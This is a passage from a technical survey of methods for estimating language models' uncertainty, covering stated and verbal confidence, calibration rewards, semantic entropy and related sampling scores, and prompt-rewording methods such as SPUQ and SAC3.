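On the four easier datasets, stated and token-based confidence had similar calibration errors on average, and stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated. The result therefore does not show that small models generally overstate their confidence by 60 points. The gap was largest where a model had low accuracy but still stated 90% confidence. The audit included no frontier models.

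Some replies contained no readable number. This happened mostly with Mistral-7B under one paraphrased prompt, where a program could extract a confidence from only 0.2%, 0.6% and 4.6% of replies on three of the datasets. Under three other prompts, the share ranged from 29% to 100%. Phi-4-mini also fell below the audit's 80% threshold once, at 75.6%. Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded combinations of model, dataset and prompt below that threshold from their calibration averages, so the MMLU-Pro figures rest on two or three prompt variants per model.

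### Words of uncertainty

A model could express doubt without being asked, for example by writing "probably St. Louis". In *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that models rarely did this without instructions, except when they refused to answer. GPT-4 rated how confident each answer sounded, and the researchers checked its ratings by hand. For 5 of 11 models, answers rated at confidence level 4 were less accurate than those rated at level 2. The confidence scores that models gave when asked were considerably better calibrated than the tone of their answers.

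More recent studies instruct the model to use such words and then test how informative they are. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used psychology research to compile a table of numerical values for 115 expressions, such as 0.50 for "toss-up" and 0.99 for "definite". Each value is based on an average of 336 human ratings. If an answer contains several expressions, the method averages their values.

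They applied the table to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. In seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, the table separated right answers from wrong ones clearly better than chance. On the science questions of SciQ, GPT-4o's words had an AUROC 5.6 points higher than semantic entropy. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's words did worse than chance.

Duan and colleagues attribute the mixed results to differences in how people and models use expressions of confidence. Their method, VOCAL, learns a new value for each expression from answers already marked right or wrong. Because there is little data on rare expressions, it pulls expressions with similar meanings towards similar values. They report that VOCAL beats other methods that need only one answer, including G-NLL, and is comparable to methods that need several. Like Tian and colleagues' second conversion table, it requires labelled answers from the model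 being assessed.

A learned table is useful only if the model uses its words consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each hedged sentence, they sampled more responses and took the share that did not contradict the sentence as the model's underlying confidence. They then averaged these values over all sentences with the same hedge, such as "I think", to get the confidence associated with that hedge for each model and dataset.

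For GPT-5, these averages predicted the confidence of new sentences from the same dataset with a mean error of 0.11, which rose to 0.26 on other datasets. The error rose for every model, though only from 0.08 to 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's errors may be small because its expressions all went with nearly the same confidence, which makes an average a good predictor.

The order of the expressions seemed more stable, but for many models this depended largely on Liu and Cohan's decision to count the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions. Without it, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it did not change for the small Qwen3-1.7B. For many models, then, whether the model hedges is a much more reliable signal than which hedge it chooses.

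These tests check whether the confidence in a model's wording matches how much its sampled answers agree, not whether the answers are correct. If a model gave the same wrong answer every time, it would count as confident, and a firm tone would be scored as appropriate.

### An internal state or a manner of speaking

One view is that a stated number is just more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which argues for a different kind of model, says that language models have learned how people express confidence, not how often people are right. Wang and Zhang also warn that stated confidence may reflect a learned communication style. The preference for multiples of five between 80% and 100% fits this view, as does the finding in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) that a model can state different confidences in responses that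 give the same answer.

The early fine-tuning experiment already contained some evidence against it. When Lin and colleagues used five confidence levels instead of percentages, arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better than words from "lowest" to "highest". GPT-3 cannot have learned from human writing that "john" means a particular confidence level. It might still have learned only which problems look hard. A simple statistical model based on features such as the number of digits did worse than GPT-3, but on questions with several right answers its Brier score was only slightly worse (0.297 versus 0.290).

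In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the network's internal activity, mainly in the company's open model Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a question and its own answer, then had it pick a confidence category without reasoning first. In their main experiments, they tested where in the text the model computes this confidence.

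The first method, steering, shifted the model's activations at one token along the direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases. Steering at the line break just after the answer raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the rating also worked, but mainly in layers 30 to 35, while steering at the token after the line break had no effect. This suggests that the model forms an assessment as it finishes the answer and retrieves it later to produce the rating.

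Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the line break stores confidence or only the answer's content by replacing its activations with those from a different question. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered a high rating, and activations from a high-confidence question raised a low one. Swaps between questions with similar confidence caused no such shift. The stored information also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not, so the rating reflects more than how predictable the wording was.

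In another test, they scrambled the answer's tokens and restored just the activations at the line break. This brought back only part of the original confidence, so other routes probably contribute too.

I think these experiments rule out the strongest version of the "manner of speaking" view, at least for this model.

The model's stated confidence depends on something the network computes about the particular answer. This assessment can be wrong, and learned habits may still affect how the model turns it into a number. Gemma's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12, so they were informative but far from perfect.

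If habit distorts only the scale of a model's stated confidence, simple rescaling should help. Tian and colleagues found that rescaling GPT-4's single confidence numbers reduced ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.350 to 0.156. Rescaling cannot help when the numbers are no better than chance at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, as with GPT-3 in Xiong and colleagues' tests.

### Training with a calibration reward

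Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, seem to state their confidence more accurately. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that they were better calibrated than non-reasoning models and that their calibration improved as the chain of thought went on. Non-reasoning models also improved after seeing three examples of this slow thinking. Tian and colleagues had found no benefit from reasoning before answering, but their prompt asked for only one sentence of explanation.

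The usual training for reasoning gives no reason to be honest about doubt, however. It rewards a correct answer with 1 and an incorrect one with 0, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score. With m equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and C the stated confidence, their method RLCR uses:

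Reward = m − (C − m)²

Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct. The expected reward is then:

p × [1 − (1 − C)²] − (1 − p) × C²

The expected score is largest when the stated confidence C equals p, the probability that the answer is right, and it is then p². If "St. Louis" has a 60% chance of being right, stating 90% confidence scores 0.27 on average, while stating 60% scores 0.36. "Chicago", with a 30% chance, can average at most 0.09. The model therefore scores best by giving its most probable answer and stating that answer's actual chance of being right.

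Under some scoring rules, a model could gain by being wrong on purpose. With a logarithmic penalty, St. Louis at 60% confidence would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, while an obviously false answer at 0% confidence would earn 0. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic reward but scores only the confidence in an answer the model has already given, which removes this incentive.

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions lacked the necessary evidence. The last two columns of the table are averages over six other datasets.

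| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness had an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it would get by always stating 100% confidence. RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point but made the stated confidence useful. It also reduced the variation in confidence among responses that reached the same answer. However, its ECE on other datasets was still large, at 0.21, so good calibration on the training task does not guarantee good calibration on other tasks.

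On HotpotQA, the average probability the correctness-trained model gave the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69. On the other datasets, its AUROC was 0.60.

Later proposals change what the reward measures. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* samples several responses to each question during training and does not use a stated confidence. It rewards agreement among correct responses and disagreement among incorrect ones, so that the share of responses giving an answer becomes a better guide to whether that answer is right.

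## Comparing repeated answers to one question, from 2023

Output-variation methods treat disagreement among a model's repeated answers to the same question as uncertainty, so they do not depend on how well the model puts its confidence into words. For example, a model that has learned where the 1904 Olympics took place should answer St. Louis almost every time, while one that is guessing may answer Chicago once and London the next time.

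Comparing repeated answers first became popular as a way to raise accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, this majority vote raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the solution's length-normalized probability gave nearly the same accuracy, 74.1%, because the model assigned similar probabilities to all its solutions.

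Wang and colleagues also found that the share of solutions agreeing with the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy, so a low share could serve as a warning. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) supports this. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.69 for perplexity and 0.64 for stated confidence. The gap between agreement and stated confidence was much smaller for GPT-4o on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries (0.69 and 0.64).

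Counting votes requires final answers that a program can extract and match exactly, such as numbers. For open-ended text, a method must first determine whether two answers agree.

### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applied the idea to whole passages. GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and then 20 more versions of each at temperature 1. Annotators checked the 1,908 sentences of the original articles and found only 27% fully accurate. SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence by how poorly the other versions support it. If an article gives a birthplace that appears in none of the 20 other versions, GPT-3 probably made it up.

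The table shows the five ways of measuring support, along with the best score from GPT-3's own token probabilities. The third column gives the area under the precision-recall curve for finding inaccurate sentences. Random guessing would get 0.73 because 73% of the sentences were inaccurate. The last column gives the correlation with human ratings of whole articles.

| Variant | How it compares a sentence with the samples | Finding inaccurate sentences | Correlation for articles |
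|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Similarity to the closest sentence in each sample | 0.820 | 0.582 |
| Question answering | Turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions and answers them from each sample | 0.843 | 0.611 |
| Word frequency | Finds the word in the sentence that is rarest in the samples | 0.856 | 0.647 |
| NLI | Probability that a sample contradicts the sentence | 0.925 | 0.741 |
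| Prompt | Asks a language model whether a sample supports the sentence | 0.934 | 0.783 |
| Token probability | None; uses the least likely token in the sentence | 0.875 | 0.578 |

Only the NLI and prompt variants beat token probability at finding inaccurate sentences, so the way of comparing texts matters as much as the sampling. *SelfCheck-Eval* later refined the word-frequency variant, which takes little compute, by counting words with very similar meanings as one word.

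Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. With this text, the prompt variant scored 0.936 for finding inaccurate sentences, barely above the 0.934 it reached with GPT-3's own samples. It did clearly better with the real text when rating whole articles, reaching a correlation of 0.859.

### Sample, compare, reduce

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) describes a procedure that fits most methods in this family. The system samples several answers, measures how similar each pair is, and reduces the similarities to one number.

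Jaccard similarity takes little compute and compares two answers by dividing the number of words they share by the total number of distinct words across both. It ignores meaning, so "It was St. Louis" and "It was not St. Louis" score 0.80, while "St. Louis" and "It was St. Louis" score only 0.50. An NLI model handles both pairs better. Wang and Zhang also describe a third option, where a small model turns each answer into a vector and the angle between the vectors measures how close the answers are in meaning.

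Some methods score a single answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) compares the answer shown to the user with 15 further samples. The exact match rate is the share of samples identical to that answer. The non-contradiction probability is the average probability, estimated by an NLI model, that a sample does not contradict it. Other methods give one score for the whole question, and the best known of these is semantic entropy.

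### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* introduced, groups sampled answers by meaning and then computes entropy over the groups.

Suppose the five samples for the Olympics question are "St. Louis", "St. Louis, Missouri", "It was St. Louis", "Chicago" and "London". An NLI model receives each answer together with the question, because "Chicago" alone is not a statement that could entail another. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other. The algorithm compares each new answer with just one member of each existing group, so these samples take five comparisons instead of the ten needed to compare every pair.

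The result is a St. Louis group with three answers and two groups with one answer each. With p(c) as the share of samples in group c:

Semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × log p(c)

= −(0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.2 × log 0.2 + 0.2 × log 0.2) = 0.95 nats

If the five strings counted as five different answers, the entropy would be log 5, or 1.61 nats, the highest possible value for five samples.

The grouping can go wrong. If the NLI model classifies "St. Louis" as not entailing "St. Louis, Missouri", the groups have sizes 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the entropy rises to 1.33. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give a real case in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They asked a Llama 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and one sampled answer was 1998 while two were 1 October 1998. The method put the two dates in separate groups and wrongly flagged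 the answer as unreliable.

### Counts or probabilities

The calculation above counts samples, so it works with a text-only interface. Farquhar and colleagues call this version discrete semantic entropy. Their main version is white-box and sums the token-based probabilities of the answers in each group. Suppose the five answers have probabilities of 0.40, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05. The group totals are 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05, or 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06 after rescaling to sum to 1. The entropy is then 0.70 nats.

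*Semantic Uncertainty* had used a different formula, the unweighted average of −log p(c) over the groups. With the totals before rescaling, this gives 1.80 for the same samples, because London counts as much as St. Louis in the average. The "semantic entropy" values reported in two papers may therefore come from different formulas.

In practice, Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version performed about as well as the weighted one.

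### The original experiments

*Semantic Uncertainty* tested the method on Meta's OPT models, using about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA, whose questions are about a supplied passage. With the largest model, which had 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the groups did nearly as well on TriviaQA (0.79) but much worse on CoQA (0.66). Ten sampled answers to a TriviaQA question contained an average of 1.9 different meanings when the model's answer was correct and 3.9 when it was wrong.

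An answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3, a lenient rule under which "Chicago, not St. Louis" would pass. The paper reports similar results with stricter rules, including exact match.

The 2024 study was broader, covering six Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral chat models on five datasets, including trivia, biomedical questions and elementary math. The models answered in full sentences, without supporting passages. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten samples per question and used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment.

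| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with worked examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored about 0.10 higher than entropy on strings, a fair measure of what grouping by meaning adds when answers are full sentences. Its score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage might shrink in larger models. The same study extended semantic entropy to biographies by turning each claim into questions, which is a form of claim-level scoring.

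### Similarity as a matter of degree

Semantic entropy treats two answers as either equivalent or completely different. Lin and colleagues instead rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1 and treat the answers as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar answers. The table gives invented similarities for three sampled answers, followed by two scores for each answer.

| | St. Louis | St. Louis, Missouri | Chicago | Degree confidence | Distance from center |
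|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| St. Louis, Missouri | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Chicago | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

An answer's degree is the sum of its row, here 1.9, 1.9 and 1.2. Dividing the degree by the number of samples gives the answer's degree confidence. The matching uncertainty score for the question is 1 minus the average of all nine similarities, or 0.44.

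The eigenvalue score estimates how many different meanings the samples contain. It is the sum of the positive eigenvalues of a normalized similarity matrix, in which each similarity is divided by the square root of the product of the two answers' degrees. Lin and colleagues write this in terms of the graph Laplacian, which is the identity matrix minus the normalized one. Here the eigenvalues are 1, 0.78 and 0.11, so the score is 1.89. Three identical answers would score 1, and three completely unrelated answers would score 3. A score just under 2 fits two cities, one of which appears in slightly different wordings.

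Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors of the same matrix as coordinates for the answers, so similar answers lie close together. An answer far from the center gets low confidence, and the overall spread of the answers is the uncertainty for the question. The distances in the table use the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

Degree and eccentricity can score St. Louis and Chicago separately, while the eigenvalue score, like semantic entropy, describes only the question.

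To test the methods, Lin and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question, discarded the least reliable cases step by step, and averaged the accuracy of the rest. For the original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on TriviaQA, this average was 61.2% with random discarding, 79.2% with semantic entropy and 85.3% with the degree score. A perfect ranking would have reached 87.0%. With Llama 2, semantic entropy did slightly better than the degree score, at 94.0% against 93.1%.

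The choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice among degree, eigenvalues and eccentricity, and entailment worked better than absence of contradiction. When asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, a model gave answers such as "There's no cure" and "a large flock of birds". These do not contradict each other, so a contradiction-based score rated the model as fairly certain. In a much later test of 21 methods, Ou and colleagues found that the degree and eigenvalue scores were the best overall.

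Kernel language entropy, proposed by Nikitin and colleagues in 2024, combines graded similarity with entropy. It builds a similarity matrix from NLI predictions and computes the matrix's von Neumann entropy, as Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*. Von Neumann entropy is the ordinary entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues, rescaled to add up to 1. The matrix in the table would give 0.85 nats. Semantic entropy, with the answers in groups of two and one, would give 0.64 nats because it ignores the difference between "St. Louis" and "St. Louis, Missouri".

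### How many samples, and at what cost

A few samples give most of the benefit. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 5 or 10 solutions, although they used 40. In Lin and colleagues' tests, even three samples greatly improved the choice of which answers to keep. Scores from the prompt variant of SelfCheckGPT had a correlation of 0.765 with human ratings using 4 samples and 0.783 using 20.

Small samples, however, can miss disagreement altogether. If a model would answer Chicago 10% of the time, five samples have a 59% chance of containing no Chicago, and twenty samples still have a 12% chance. Small samples also produce many tied scores. Five answers can form groups in only seven combinations of sizes, so discrete semantic entropy can take only seven values, and every question with five matching answers gets a score of zero. Weighting by token probabilities breaks some of the ties between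 questions whose answers disagree, but not the ties at zero.

With ordinary sampling, many of the samples also repeat the most likely answer. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) therefore steers the model towards samples with different meanings and reports better results than earlier methods on free-form questions.

Entropy also depends on the sampling temperature. For the first-token probabilities used earlier (0.70, 0.20 and 0.10), it is 0.35 nats at temperature 0.5, 0.80 at temperature 1 and 1.02 at temperature 2, so a threshold chosen at one temperature is wrong at another. At temperature 0, all samples should be identical, which leaves the methods no variation to measure. *Semantic Uncertainty* reports its best AUROC at temperature 0.5, which balanced variety against accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and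 did not find the method particularly sensitive to such settings.

Generating the samples usually takes most of the computation. Ten samples require about ten times as much computation as one answer, though a system can generate them in parallel to save time. Comparing them can require much less. The NLI model in *Semantic Uncertainty* has 1.5 billion parameters and compares a pair of answers faster than the 30-billion-parameter OPT model generates one token. The prompt variant of SelfCheckGPT requires much more computation because it makes a separate language-model call for each combination of sentence and sample, which comes to 38,160 calls for 1,908 sentences and 20 samples.

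Bouchard and Chauhan advise against NLI-based scores where users need a fast reply. Where token probabilities are available, Aichberger and colleagues' results for the single-answer score G-NLL make the extra computation hard to justify for short phrases.

### What agreement measures

All these scores measure the spread of the model's answer distribution at the chosen temperature, so they contain no information about the world beyond what the model has learned. Even when scaled from 0 to 1, they are not probabilities of being correct. For example, Bouchard and Chauhan convert discrete semantic entropy to a confidence score by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1. The five Olympics samples get a score of 1 − 0.95/1.61 = 0.41, although 60% of them say St. Louis.

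Such a score can still be useful. On an open-domain version of Natural Questions, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered 28% of the questions correctly. Among the answers that the best black-box method scored above 0.6, 63% were correct.

Farquhar and colleagues expect semantic entropy to catch confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw could have produced a different one. A model that learned a popular misconception is wrong for another reason and may repeat the same mistake every time. If all five sampled answers are Chicago, semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if all five were St. Louis.

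In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this failure. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 were all wrong and had the same meaning. They tested how well different scores separated correct answers from self-consistent errors, and from an equal number of errors that varied between samples. The table gives average AUROC for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and SciQ.

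| Score | Errors repeated every time | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Classifier on the model's internal states | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy was almost certain to fail this test, because the test selects errors that show no disagreement. Correct answers sometimes vary a little, so they look less certain than the repeated errors, which explains the AUROC below 0.5. The other rows are more informative because they show that token probability and P(True) also got worse. Adding one of them would therefore recover only part of what the agreement score misses.

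The problem may be worse in larger models. Across nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer with size, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, and so made up a growing share of the mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues had argued that confabulations are a main category of error, because semantic entropy outperformed a classifier that could also detect other kinds. These findings can both be true, but Farquhar and colleagues' would be less reassuring if the share of repeated errors kept growing in stronger models.

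A second model can help because models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Tan and colleagues therefore fed the first model's answer to another model and trained a classifier on both models' internal states. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best results came from using the larger model's states alone. The method works, but it needs labelled answers and white-box access to the checking model, so it loses much of the appeal of repeated sampling, which needs neither.

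### Asking why the samples differ

More recent work tries to identify the cause of the disagreement as well as measure its size. When the entropy of ten sampled answers is above a threshold, Nan and colleagues give the question and answers to a second language model. This model classifies the cause as an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or both, and names the missing fact if there is one.

For example, when asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes answered Robert Borden, who served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, who then took over. Each answer is right for part of the year, so the answers varied because the question was ambiguous. In another case, a model gave conflicting answers about the energy changes in a flashlight, and the second model attributed this to confusion over whether a battery stores chemical or electrical energy.

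To test the diagnoses, Nan and colleagues clarified the questions and sampled again. Disagreement fell sharply for questions diagnosed as ambiguous but changed little when the diagnosis was missing knowledge. The diagnosing model, OpenAI's o1-mini, was stronger than the models it examined and had access to the question, so some of its success may reflect its own knowledge. The threshold also excludes repeated errors, since they show no disagreement to diagnose.

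Walha and colleagues separate the causes numerically. A language model first writes several possible interpretations of the question, and the model under test answers each one several times. The method then splits the von Neumann entropy of all the answers into two parts:

Total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each interpretation + uncertainty between interpretations

"Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" could refer to a team or a player. If a model always answers "the New York Yankees" for the team and "Yogi Berra" for the player, the uncertainty within each interpretation is zero, and all the disagreement comes from the question's ambiguity. Walha and colleagues count this disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement within an interpretation as epistemic. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* uses the labels differently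 and classifies semantic entropy itself as aleatoric.

The method outperformed earlier ones at detecting ambiguous questions and at predicting correctness, but it needs a full set of samples for every interpretation, so five interpretations with five answers each take 25 generations. Because the model answers a different question under each interpretation, the differences between answers no longer come from chance alone.

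## Changing the wording of the question, from 2023

Repeated sampling misses errors that the model makes every time it gets the same prompt. Input manipulation, or test-time augmentation, therefore changes the prompt as well. The technique comes from image classification, where a program flips a picture, crops it or changes its contrast, runs the classifier on every version and combines the predictions. A flipped picture of a cat still shows a cat, so the label should stay the same. Text is harder to alter without affecting the answer, because a single new word can change the meaning of a question.

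In *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023) tried the technique on seven models from the T5 family, using 12,500 facts such as where a person died. They automatically generated 29 variants of each question by swapping in synonyms, translating the question into another language and back, or deleting common words. For each answer, they added up the probabilities the model gave it across all 30 prompts, then chose the answer with the largest total. The confidence in that answer was its total divided by the sum of all the totals.

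Accuracy rose for three of the seven models and fell for the others. The three that improved had at most 3 billion parameters, but size did not reliably predict improvement, since the smallest FLAN-T5 model lost accuracy. Calibration improved in all four models that Kamoda and colleagues compared, because fewer wrong answers had high confidence.

Bad rewrites caused most of the losses. One model correctly answered that the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer is buried in Heidelberg. Translating the question into Japanese and back garbled it into one about "the goodly places", and the model's answer changed to the Mount of Olives. The 30 prompts produced 18 different answers, with seven prompts giving "Erlangen, Germany" and four giving "Heidelberg". When the researchers used GPT-3 to write the paraphrases instead and dropped one type of fact that was especially hard to paraphrase, accuracy improved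 for every T5 model tested except the largest.

### Changes that should not affect the answer

The meaning of a changed answer depends on how the question changed. A paraphrase, a typing error or stray punctuation should not change the answer, so a different answer suggests that the model has not learned the fact reliably. Clarifying an ambiguous question often should change the answer, so a different answer in that case is a sign that the original question was ambiguous.

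SPUQ, from Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, looks for fragility. It alters the prompt in one of three ways:

- One call to ChatGPT produces several paraphrases.
- A program adds dummy text, such as line breaks or extra question marks, before or after the question.
- In chat models, a program replaces the system message, for example changing "You are a helpful assistant" to "You are a friendly assistant".

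SPUQ can also change the sampling temperature. The model answers the original question x₀ and each altered version x₁ to x_k once, giving answers y₀ to y_k. With s as a measure of text similarity, the confidence in the original answer is:

C = [w₁ × s(y₀, y₁) + … + w_k × s(y₀, y_k)] / (w₁ + … + w_k), where w_i = s(x₀, x_i)

Suppose three rewrites of the Olympics question have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The model answers St. Louis to the original and the first two rewrites but Chicago to the third. If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and different ones 0, confidence is (0.9 + 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.77. Without weights, it would be 2 / 3 = 0.67. A second method averages a confidence score for each answer, taken from token probabilities or the model's stated confidence. Neither method was best in every test.

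In one case, GPT-3 assigned a 92% probability to "No" when asked whether Jay-Z would reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar. Jay-Z is older, so the correct answer is yes. Two of four paraphrases produced "Yes", and SPUQ's confidence was 0.50.

SPUQ reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 50% on average compared with the baselines, across five GPT and PaLM models and four question sets. The reduction ranged from 30% to 70% depending on the model and dataset. On a summarization task, GPT-3's ECE was 0.214 with SPUQ and 0.393 with repeated sampling. The benefit levelled off at about five altered prompts.

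Rewording accounts for only part of SPUQ's improvement. Gao and colleagues used 30 labelled examples to choose the settings, including temperature, for each model and dataset. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, they raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 or 2.0. A higher temperature makes answers disagree more on every question, which reduces overconfidence even if the wording stays the same. But SPUQ's confidence also had the highest correlation with accuracy in most cases, so the method did more than lower every score.

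*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses wrong answers that a model gives consistently when sampled repeatedly. In their example, a model asked "Is 3691 a prime number?" repeatedly answered no, giving 7 and 13 as divisors one time and 7 and 19 another. When asked "Is the number 3691 prime?", the model correctly answered yes.

SAC3 prompts a language model to write ten questions equivalent to the original, then has it check each one against the original and discards any that fail. It compares question–answer pairs instead of answers alone, because "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "no" to "Does 3691 have any divisors besides 1 and itself?" Some versions also put the questions to a second model.

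With GPT-3.5, rewording raised AUROC from 0.742 to 0.813 on HotpotQA and from 0.705 to 0.772 on Natural Questions. A much larger gain on prime numbers, from 0.659 to 0.994, is less informative because the correct answer to every question in that test was "yes". Any rewording that made the model favour "yes" would have scored almost perfectly.

### Simple rules and an inverse score

A person can also reword a question by hand. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) tested four rules for rewording multiple-choice science questions: replace words with synonyms, change the sentence structure, rewrite the question more freely, or expand it with extra context. The model under test wrote ten rewrites of each question and answered each rewrite with greedy decoding. It gave the most common answer as its final answer, and that answer's share of the ten was the confidence.

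Expansion and synonyms worked best overall. With expansion, Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.847 on ARC-Challenge, compared with 0.741 for its own answer probabilities. But accuracy fell from 74.2% to 60.2%, because the system now returned the majority answer to the rewrites. The two AUROC figures therefore cover different sets of answers. SPUQ avoids this drop in accuracy by keeping the original answer and using the rewrites only to score it.

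Inverse-Entropy, from Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, asks which questions could have led to a given answer. It takes the original question and nine paraphrases, with several answers to each. One table holds the similarities among the questions and another those among the answers. The method rescales every row to sum to 1 and multiplies the answer table by the question table. The i-th diagonal entry of the product, q_i, represents the probability of question i given its own answer. The score is:

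Inverse-Entropy = −(q₁ × log q₁ + … + q₁₀ × log q₁₀)

The method repeats this for random selections of the sampled answers and averages the results.

For example, suppose each pair of questions has a similarity of 0.8. If all ten answers are identical, the score is 2.30. If no two answers have anything in common, it is 2.57. But if the questions are perfectly similar, the score is 2.30 in both cases, so disagreement among the answers has no effect. The method therefore requires paraphrases that differ measurably from one another. This may help explain why AUROC rose when Song and colleagues used a more varied set of rewrites, which a program made by swapping words and recombining pieces of sentences.

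Inverse-Entropy had the highest AUROC of the methods tested with GPT-3.5 on all five datasets, from 0.695 on GSM8K to 0.788 on TriviaQA. It clearly beat the best earlier method only on MMLU, where it scored 0.780 against 0.648. On the other four datasets, its lead was about the size of the error in each figure or smaller. With one answer per question, its MMLU score fell to 0.604, so paraphrasing without repeated sampling did not produce the lead. Wang and Zhang therefore class Inverse-Entropy and SPUQ as sampling methods that perturb the input.

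### Clarifications that should change the answer

The question "Which city won the right to host the 1904 Olympics?" has two defensible answers, because the Games were first awarded to Chicago and then moved to St. Louis. A model that has learned this history may still alternate between the two.

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separates this ambiguity from missing knowledge. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, such as "This means the original choice" and "This means the final choice". The model under test answers each clarified question ten times, and a language model groups the answers by meaning. The method then splits the entropy of the pooled answers into the average entropy within each clarification and a part that comes from differences between clarifications, the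 same split that Walha and colleagues later used.

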